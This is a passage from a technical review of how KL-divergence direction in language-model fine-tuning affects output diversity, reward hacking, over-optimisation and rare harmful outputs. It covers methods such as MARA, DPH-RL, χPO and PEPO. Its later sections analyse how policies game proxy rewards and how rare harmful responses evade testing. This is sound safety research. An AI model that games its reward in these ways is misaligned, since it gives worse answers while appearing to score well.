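EXO and NCA also lack independent tests under the conditions that favour them. Both can use several scored responses to each prompt, but Li and Gorbatovski et al. used only pairs. The four-candidate comparison by Ji et al. remains the best evidence that reversing the divergence helps, but it used settings chosen for EXO.

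A clean test of the effect of KL direction would give both losses the same candidate responses and rewards, tune each loss separately, and increase the number of candidates until the theorems about forward and reverse KL begin to apply. It would also need a task with a known reward, such as the film reviews, so that researchers could estimate how far each policy is from the reward-tilted distribution. The benchmarks in the independent studies measure only response quality, and a policy can score well on them while being far from that distribution.

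## How much diversity survives training

Training can make a policy less varied in two ways. The target distribution may concentrate on a few responses, so that even a perfect fit loses the rest. Alternatively, the target may be varied, but the trained policy may miss part of it. Reversing the KL direction used to fit the target can help only with the second problem, because the reward, the reference model and β determine the target.

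In practice, models lose diversity both because the target distribution is concentrated and because training only approximates it. When rewards vary by degree, commonly used values of β give a very concentrated target. When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, the target keeps the reference model's variety among the right answers, so any further loss of variety comes from how training approximates the target. Forward-KL methods have kept more variety in several experiments, sometimes with lower accuracy, but most of these experiments also changed something besides the direction of the KL divergence.

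### Measuring diversity

Variety of wording is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers count the distinct n-grams (short runs of words) in a set of responses, or compute the policy's entropy, which is higher when its next word is harder to predict. To measure variety of content, they convert responses into vectors called embeddings and compute the distances between them, or use a classifier to count how many responses differ in substance. Neither kind of measure captures the range of viewpoints a model expresses, since a model can argue for one position in many ways.

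For problems with checkable answers, the usual measure of diversity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability s, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. This depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so a policy with one memorised solution scores the same as one with ten solutions of the same total probability. Pass@k does detect when a policy never solves some problems. A policy that always solves 60% of problems and never solves the others has a pass@k of 60% at every k, while one that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%.

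### Targets that are concentrated by design

Under the tilted distribution, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to calculate the target's diversity before any training. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies them by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. An entropy bonus has the same weakness, because its target also depends exponentially on the reward.

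When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the target distribution as under the reference model. If the reference model writes one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, the first proof is also a hundred times as likely under the target. Neither lowering β nor improving exploration changes this ratio.

When the better response is the rarer one, β determines which response is more likely under the target distribution. In one of the paper's simulations, the more common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the target only at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The better response is 22 times as likely as the other at β = 0.05, and ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

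Switching to a forward-KL regulariser does not remove these problems, although its target concentrates more slowly as β shrinks.

Some disagreement about mode collapse comes from differing definitions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every possible action a nonzero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires every high-reward response to have a high probability. A high-reward response with a probability of 1 in 22,000 meets the first standard but not the second, and a user would almost never see it.

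### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target through the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference model is most likely to write. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Every response y above it gets

r(z) + β log( π₀(z)/π₀(y) ).

The second term cancels the reference model's preference for z over y, so all the good responses have equal probability under the new target. Here is an invented example with β = 0.1:

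| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted distribution | MARA reward | MARA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0.091 | 1.23 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.00002 |

The formula assumes a reverse-KL regulariser. With a forward-KL regulariser, the same rewards would overshoot, giving A 0.21 and B 0.75. A second version of the algorithm assigns the anchor's reward to good responses and uses the anchor's reference probability in the penalty, which would make A and B equal under either regulariser.

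MARA gives each accepted response the same target probability, so a solution that can be phrased in more ways gets a larger total share. If one solution has a thousand acceptable phrasings and another has ten, the first gets 99% of the probability. MARA also removes the reference model's preference for natural text among the accepted responses, so an odd but correct answer becomes as likely as a fluent one. The threshold therefore has to exclude every response the developer does not want. In practice, the algorithm can adjust the probabilities of only the responses it samples, which limits its effect on very rare ones.

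In the simplest test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. With ordinary KL regularisation, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. Many of the MARA runs gave the two answers about equally often.

In a more realistic test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts with a reward model and evaluated on creative questions. One baseline, RLOO, is a form of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average of the others.

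| Training | Reward from a second model | Distinct n-grams | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL regulariser | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL regulariser | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

All four methods increased variety of wording but reduced embedding diversity, so whether training made this model more diverse depends on the measure. MARA with a forward-KL regulariser had the most distinct answers, but the standard errors in that column are about 0.25, and the reverse-KL version's lead over the baselines is too small to distinguish from noise.

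A drug-discovery experiment had a similar result. MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm on both tasks. On one task, it found 6,834 of these molecules compared with 6,569, but fewer structurally separate groups of molecules, 59 compared with 67.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and restricted policies

Rewards that only mark answers right or wrong give a more varied target. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman shows that as β falls, the tilted distribution approaches the *filtered model*, the reference model restricted to correct answers. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted distribution is only 0.0004 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore removes wrong answers from the target without narrowing the range of right ones.

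The reward-tilted target can't explain a fall in pass@k on the training problems, because tilting towards correct answers raises their total probability on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves. At β = 0.1, a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts has a target success rate of 96%. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* reports that reinforcement learning often leaves pass@k below its starting level at large k. The cause must be how the policy approximates the target, how far training gets, or how the policy generalises to new problems.

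Dymetman attributes the loss of variety to misspecification. A language model can easily learn to write one correct answer every time, but it may be unable to reproduce the filtered model's full distribution. The RLHF objective is accuracy minus β times the KL from the reference model, so as β falls, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

One of the paper's examples compares two policies over five responses, three of them correct. The first policy is right 93% of the time and differs from the filtered model by 0.07 in total variation (the probability that would have to move to make them identical). The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer and differs from the filtered model by 0.54. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores better on the objective.

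Dymetman also trained a tiny language model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 sequences. The model conditions each token only on the one before it, so it generates the third token without access to the first.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
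| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. Misspecification explains only part of the collapse, although the paper attributes all of it to misspecification. A policy with this limited memory can be right every time only if it uses at most three of the nine correct sequences, so some loss of diversity is unavoidable at high accuracy. The further drop from three sequences to one is a failure of optimisation, because gradient ascent did not find a better policy that was available. A policy that keeps 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions is as accurate as one that produces only 000 and is closer to the reference model, so it scores higher on the objective at every β.

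Dymetman found the same kind of failure even in a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. The policy collapsed when trained at a small β from the start, but collapsed much less when training began from a solution found at a moderate β.

In this example, a forward-KL fit to the filtered model keeps more variety than the collapsed policy but is much less accurate. The best such fit is right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model and nearly 100% for the collapsed policy. A policy that does not condition on the first token can cover all nine correct sequences only by also producing many incorrect ones. Neither direction of KL gives a policy that is both accurate and varied here, because the policy class does not contain one.

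Developers can avoid some of the collapse by not making β smaller than necessary. For a target that is right 90% of the time, a β of 0.23 is enough if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 is enough if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target accuracy first and calculating β from it.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* found a milder form of this trade-off in language models. It fitted them to the filtered model using a family of divergences that moves gradually from reverse KL to forward KL.

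### Forward-KL penalties in practice

Most experiments on KL direction and diversity have changed the regulariser rather than the divergence used to fit the policy to its target distribution. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extended DPO to other regularisers under the name f-DPO. The forward-KL version gave the most varied responses but agreed with human preferences less often than ordinary DPO, while the Jensen–Shannon version offered a compromise between the two goals. The forward-KL version also did worse than ordinary DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics tests.

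*The Choice of Divergence* reports gains in both accuracy and variety from a forward-KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Its method, DPH-RL, samples the starting model's answers to each problem and uses them to divide the problems into two groups. On problems that the model does not reliably solve, it trains for reward with no KL penalty. On problems that the model nearly always solves, it trains only with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

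In the forward-KL version of DPH-RL, the penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own answers. DPH-RL keeps a nearly solved problem only if a newly sampled answer is correct, and then trains on that answer. Filtering for correct answers barely changes the starting model's distribution on these problems, so the penalty also approximates a forward-KL fit to the target. But each problem contributes only one recorded answer, and the loss on that problem would be lowest if the policy always gave that answer. Any variety therefore has to come from generalising across problems.

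In tests on mathematics and database queries with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or no KL penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The researchers also report that a reverse-KL objective produced one style of solution, while a forward-KL objective produced several. However, DPH-RL also changes which problems the penalty applies to and rehearses correct answers, so its lead over ordinary GRPO does not show how much the direction of the KL matters.

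*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL between the policy and the reference model while training with a reverse-KL penalty. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π || π₀), but KL(π₀ || π) fell much more slowly, which the paper interprets as evidence that the policy dropped parts of the reference distribution. A policy that avoids the reference model's wrong answers will also have a large KL(π₀ || π), so a large value is not necessarily a bad sign. But the tilted distribution would show the opposite pattern. If the reference model were right half the time, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 would lower the target's KL(π₀ || π) from 49 to 4.3 and leave its KL(π || π₀) at about 0.69. The policies in *ARMOR* were therefore probably far from their targets, whether because of misspecification or because training stopped early.

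The implementation of the penalty also affects diversity. Common implementations of GRPO omit each token's effect on the penalty for later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* corrects this by including the log-ratios of later tokens in each token's weight. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this correction raised pass@16 and kept entropy higher than conventional penalties did, while still using reverse KL.

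Weakening or replacing the usual penalty has drawbacks too. *SAGE* (2026) reviews earlier attempts, including forward-KL penalties and no penalty, and notes that they can improve pass@k but often make training unstable or lower pass@1.

### Matching rewards within groups of samples

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to approximate a forward-KL fit during reinforcement learning. Their method, DMPO, shares its name with the unrelated method for diffusion models described earlier. For each group of eight responses from the policy, it computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. It then computes the policy's shares from each response's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. The method doesn't use the reference model, so its target differs from the usual tilted distribution.

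The squared difference is a poor substitute for forward KL when the policy has nearly lost a good response. Li and colleagues chose it because the forward-KL gradient contains the ratio of the target share to the policy's share, which can become very large. The forward-KL gradient still stays bounded, because the gradient of a softmax share is proportional to the share itself, which cancels the ratio's denominator. In the earlier example, where the policy gives one of two equally good responses a probability of only 0.001, a step on the squared difference changes the gap between their logits about 500 times less than a forward-KL step and about seven times less than a reverse-KL step.

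Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also changes what matching the target means. At the paper's temperature of 1/15, a reward gap of 0.1 gives target odds of about 4.5 to 1. To match these odds, the average log-probabilities must differ by 1.5 per token. For two responses of 400 tokens each, the total log-probabilities then differ by 600, so the policy would almost never produce the worse one. The paper is therefore wrong to claim that perfect matching makes the policy sample responses in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. However, matching does give equal probabilities to responses of the same length and reward, which the tilted distribution would not do.

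The main experiments used hard optimisation problems on graphs, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Each answer's quality score compares it with a standard solver's answer, and invalid answers score zero. The table shows average quality scores and average accuracy on six mathematics tests, all as percentages. *FlowRL* (2025) also matches the policy to a reward distribution, but Li and colleagues classify it as a reverse-KL method.

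| Training | Problems shown as images | Problems in text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| *FlowRL* | 38.9 | – | 40.2 |
| Matching term alone | 38.5 | – | – |
| GRPO plus matching term | 43.1 | 43.9 | 44.5 |

The combination clearly did better than GRPO, but the matching term alone did not, so the result gives little support to the idea that a forward-KL fit was what GRPO lacked. The combined method also had lower entropy than GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret this as confident reasoning with varied strategies, but they did not count strategies. A term that pushes the probabilities of better and worse responses so far apart would also be expected to lower entropy.

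The paper's best evidence for diversity comes from repeated sampling. With 16 attempts per problem, the quality score reached 58.3% for the combined method and 51.9% for GRPO. This gap could come from more varied solutions or from better solutions on average. The paper's single-attempt score in this test is 25.9%, far below the 43.1% in its main results, so the size of the improvement from sampling is hard to interpret.

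*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) uses forward KL to fit the reward-tilted distribution, for language models that generate text by removing noise. The method weights sampled responses because it has no samples from that distribution. The researchers found that the plain version fails when training batches are small, so they subtract a baseline from the weights. Without a baseline, every weight is positive, and training raises the probability of each sampled response, including wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline restores a negative gradient, which is part of what makes reinforcement learning effective.

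### Rewarding diversity directly

Developers can also make diversity part of the reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rewarding the Rare* that keeping individual tokens unpredictable does not ensure that a model finds different solutions, so they reward solution strategies that are rare within a set of responses. Such rewards depend on how the developer measures difference. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists ways for a policy to look diverse without being useful, such as switching languages, padding its answers or writing irrelevant ones. Its method therefore rewards diversity only in responses above a quality threshold.

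### Viewpoints

None of these experiments measures variety of viewpoints, but the formula for the target distribution shows how training can reduce it. Suppose a contested question has two answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and 60% of judges prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log 1.5 (about 0.41). At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives the answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, matching the judges' preferences. At β = 0.1, it gives them 98.3% and 1.7%. A forward-KL regulariser at the same β would leave the minority's answer with about 11%.

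The minority's answer nearly disappears even though the reward model is accurate and the fit is perfect. Fitting the same tilted distribution with forward KL would not restore it. MARA would give the two answers equal probability if both passed its threshold, which would overrepresent the minority. Developers have to decide which proportions are right before they can choose a target that produces them.

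## Reward hacking and rare harmful outputs

The direction of KL divergence also comes up in arguments about safety. Training uses a *proxy reward*, a learned or scripted score that stands in for what people want. A policy can raise this score without giving better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking* or over-optimisation. One claim is that a mass-covering fit resists reward hacking because it does not concentrate on a single high-scoring peak. Another is that it leaves a small probability of harmful responses that a mode-seeking fit would remove.

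Neither claim applies to an exact fit, which reproduces the target distribution and any errors in it. When the fit is imperfect, the first claim holds only if the proxy reward is wrong about the main peak. The second claim has a sounder basis, but both directions of KL allow harmful responses to become far more common than under the target.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, and the proxy reward scores it 1 point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the response's odds by about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the probability is 99.8%. A model that fits the tilted distribution exactly gives the response these probabilities, whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL.

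When the fit is imperfect, the result depends on where the error is. In the two-peak example from the first section, the target had 40% of its probability around −4 and 60% around +4, and the policy was a single bell curve. The table shows how much probability each fit puts within two units of each peak.

| Region | Target | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the smaller peak | 38% | 20% | Almost 0 |
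| Near the larger peak | 57% | 28% | 95% |
| Elsewhere | 5% | 52% | 5% |

If the larger peak exists only because the proxy overrates those responses, the reverse-KL fit produces them 95% of the time and the forward-KL fit 28%. If the proxy instead overrates the responses in the smaller peak, the reverse-KL fit almost never produces them, while the forward-KL fit produces them 20% of the time. The forward-KL fit also puts half its probability on responses that the target rarely produces, and those responses may be good or bad.

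Ji and colleagues write that because EXO and PPO are both mode-seeking, it is more important for these methods that the reward model captures the true modes. They also report some over-optimisation in their experiments. The table shows how often responses beat the dataset's preferred ones, as judged by the reward model used in training and by GPT-4.

| Method | Summaries, reward model (%) | Summaries, GPT-4 (%) | Dialogue, reward model (%) | Dialogue, GPT-4 (%) |
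|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised DPO, K = 4 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 81.3 | 49.0 |
| EXO, K = 4 | 76.4 | 64.0 | 87.2 | 60.0 |
| PPO | 58.3 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 samples | 75.8 | 60.0 | 98.2 | 63.0 |

In these experiments, the first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the KL's direction. On summaries, EXO's win rate was 12 points lower with GPT-4 as the judge, while DPO's barely changed. On dialogue, DPO's fell by 32 points and EXO's by 27. The gaps therefore don't show that either direction is more prone to reward hacking. Win rates on 100 prompts also don't measure how often rare harmful responses occur.

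Best-of-128 had the largest drop on both tasks, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the method not accounting for how far it moves from the reference model. But the drop occurred even though the method stays fairly close to that model. Choosing among 128 samples cannot raise any response's probability more than 128-fold, and it keeps the KL from the reference model below 3.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms).

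### How much KL a harmful tail costs

The *data-processing inequality* gives a lower bound on the divergence that a harmful tail adds. It states that sorting responses into groups and comparing only the group totals never increases KL. If a set of responses has total probability a under the target and b under the policy, then

KL(target || policy) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Swapping a and b gives the bound for reverse KL. The two sides are equal when the policy has the same relative probabilities as the target within the set and outside it. The table compares adding a harmful tail with losing a good mode.

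| Change from target to policy | Least forward KL | Least reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful set rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| Good mode falls from 30% to one in a million | 3.53 | 0.36 |

The penalty for losing the good mode is about 350 times the penalty for adding the harmful tail under forward KL, and about four times under reverse KL. If a policy can avoid only one of these errors, both divergences therefore favour adding the harmful tail, but forward KL does so much more strongly.

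The bound also limits how often a policy with a given divergence from the target can produce harmful responses. The next table assumes that the target produces them once in a million responses.

| KL between policy and target (nats) | Most harmful responses in ten million, forward KL | Most harmful responses in ten million, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 2,300 |
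| 0.0001 | 1,100 | 380 |

These are worst cases, and training may not produce them. But even a divergence of 0.01 nats is much smaller than the lowest in the one-parameter example, which was 0.129. To guarantee that harmful responses are at most ten times as common as under the target, a developer would need a forward KL below 0.000007 or a reverse KL below 0.000014. A small divergence in either direction therefore gives little reassurance about rare harms.

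Ordinary testing can miss harmful responses this rare. A policy that gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of giving none in a test of 1,000 responses. Over ten million queries, it would give about 1,000 harmful responses.

The direction of KL can make a large difference when a model cannot tell a harmful response from a good one. Suppose the target gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, a good response 10%, and another good response the rest, but the policy must give the first two equal probability. The forward-KL fit gives each of them 5%, the average of their target probabilities, which keeps half of the first good response's probability but makes the harmful one far more common. The reverse-KL fit gives each about 0.035%, because it uses the geometric mean. This makes the harmful response much rarer than under forward KL, but the policy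 almost never produces the first good response.

This example supports the claim that mass-covering fits preserve harmful tails, but it does not show how often language models confuse responses in this way. The density-ratio plot for DPO, which covers only continuations that appeared in 256 samples, does not show this either.

### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label the training data for a second, proxy reward model, then optimised against the proxy with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling and tracked the gold model's score. The relationship between optimisation and gold score had a different mathematical form for each method, and its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy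 model.

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit during training, but the policy's responses can still improve and then get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, with seven values of β for each. SLiC stops increasing the margin between a pair's responses once it is large enough. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

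With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a small β often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model moved furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model, and the largest of them showed little or no decline.

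The curve d(a − b log d) fitted the win rates well, where d is the square root of KL(π || π₀) and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao et al. had used the same formula for reinforcement learning. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports a rise and then a fall in win rate as d grows more than it supports this particular formula.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted which checkpoints would write good summaries. The implicit reward depended more on length in smaller models. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not stop the decline.

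Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against an estimate of KL(π₀ || π), which they call the forward KL, and found a similar hump. Over-optimisation therefore appears with either direction of the KL between the policy and the reference model. The plot does not test a forward-KL fit, because that would use the KL from the target distribution, not from the reference model.

These results are evidence against the idea that DPO is mass-covering and therefore safe from over-optimisation. They do not show that a true forward-KL fit would behave the same way, because the DPO loss on recorded pairs does not determine the probability of unseen responses.

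### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail to limit reward hacking if the proxy reward's errors are sometimes very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful on average than the reference model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

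The proof uses the same two-group sum as the tail calculation. If we raise the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to 10/t, those responses contribute at least 10 to the average proxy reward. In the table, the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL from reference, heavy tail | KL from reference, light tail |
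|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in average reward from ever rarer and more extreme responses, with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. In the last row, the policy gives such a response once in 100,000 attempts, compared with once in 10¹⁸ for the reference model.

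This failure affects both forward and reverse KL, because a heavy-tailed reward makes the partition function infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist. Real models have a limited response length, so their rewards are finite, but a reward distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem, though it may misrepresent goals for which extreme outcomes are important, such as trading profits.

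Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find more extreme scores, and these two early reward models are limited evidence about later ones.

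Optimisation can be unsafe even when the error is light-tailed. They prove that lowering β eventually raises utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. But real errors are often related to utility. In one of their examples, only mediocre responses have noisy scores, so the highest scores come almost entirely from them. Expected utility approaches 1 as the score threshold rises (the paper gives 0), however good the best responses are. They suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and his co-authors saw over-optimisation.

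### Replacing the KL penalty

Preference data can also leave the reward of a rare response unknown, and a KL penalty does little to keep the policy from making that response much more likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a one-line change to DPO called χPO. If z is the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), DPO's implicit reward is β log z, while χPO uses β(z + log z). At β = 0.1, increasing z from 1 to 10, which makes the response ten times as likely, raises its implicit reward by 0.23 under DPO and by 1.13 under χPO.

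The extra term comes from adding a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilted distribution can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the χ² penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. The harmful response in the earlier example had a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, its probability is about nine in a million under χPO's target, compared with 2.2% under the tilted distribution.

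Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a problem that has four responses. Suppose there are 1,000 preference pairs, and the reference model gives:

- a safe answer 50%, with a true reward of 0.5;
- answer X 0.05%, with a true reward of 1;
- answer Y 0.05%, with a true reward of 0;
- a fourth answer 49.9%, with a true reward of 0.

About 14% of the time, none of the pairs includes X or Y, so we can't tell from the data which is good. The table gives the exact optimum for three regularisers at β = 0.05, for the case where the learned reward ranks X and Y the wrong way round.

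| Regulariser | Safe answer | Answer Y | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, as in DPO | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.022 |
| Forward KL | 5.0% | 92.5% | 0.025 |
| χ² plus reverse KL, as in χPO | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.497 |

The reference model's true average reward is about 0.25, so training with either KL regulariser makes the policy much worse. At β = 0.5, forward KL is riskier, giving Y a probability of 25%, compared with 0.2% under reverse KL. Forward KL adds only a small penalty for moving probability onto a rare response, however rare the response is, as in the tail-cost calculation. A mass-covering regulariser therefore offers no general protection against reward hacking.

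In this small problem, DPO can do well with the right β. At β = 0.145, it gives the safe answer a probability of 94%. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that, in general, no choice of β makes DPO work well, even with a supervised fine-tuning term added to its loss.

The main theorem for χPO shows that it can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The number of pairs it needs depends on that policy's coverage and grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy it could produce. The theorem assumes that the recorded responses came from the reference model and that the policy class contains the regularised optimum.

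### When nobody knows where the responses came from

Many preference datasets violate the first of those assumptions. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, and outside developers cannot obtain the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that doesn't need these probabilities.

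PEPO divides the preference pairs into L subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. To generate a response, it weights each candidate by the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns it, after correcting for each policy's overall level. A response that has a high probability under only one policy therefore gets little weight. PEPO can sample from this distribution by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. This is slow when the policies disagree, so in the larger experiments PEPO combines them token by token instead.

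The theorem's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison. But it applies to a finite list of prompts and responses with no generalisation between them, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for language models. Barla and colleagues describe extending the result to general policy classes as the most important open question.

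In the experiments, training continued for several passes through UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 rose during the first few passes and then fell sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when L was at least 3 for the Llama model and at least 2 for the 7-billion-parameter models. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. The table compares PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation, each at its best checkpoint.

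| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead may come partly from combining several models, which often improves performance by itself. PEPO protects only against errors on which the policies disagree. If judges consistently prefer long answers to correct ones, every subset contains the same bias, and all L policies will learn it. χPO has a similar limit, because its theorem treats the judges' underlying reward as the true one.

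### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Developers can also estimate rare failures directly from the trained policy. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

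1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. If each of a million queries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

A small test may miss the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues found that, for the highest elicitation probabilities, −log Q(n) often falls approximately as a power of n, where Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds. They fit this power law to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

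Suppose −log Q is 12 for one query in 100 and 9 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by 0.75, so it should be about 3.8 for one query in a million. The elicitation probability would rise from 0.0006% to 2.2%, although nobody has tested a query with a probability that high.

The method was tested on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which a model can compute without sampling. Smaller tests that sampled whole responses and checked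 them for a key word also gave accurate forecasts.

The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so they do not cover users who adapt their attacks to the model. In the largest experiments, the forecasts extended three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, still far short of billions of queries.

The measurements used by Jones and colleagues would suit a test of KL direction, although their study did not compare training losses. Researchers could train one policy with forward KL and another with reverse KL on the same candidates and rewards, match the two policies on true reward, and compare the probabilities they give to known harmful responses. None of the experiments described here included this comparison, so there is no direct evidence on whether KL direction changes the rate of rare harmful outputs.
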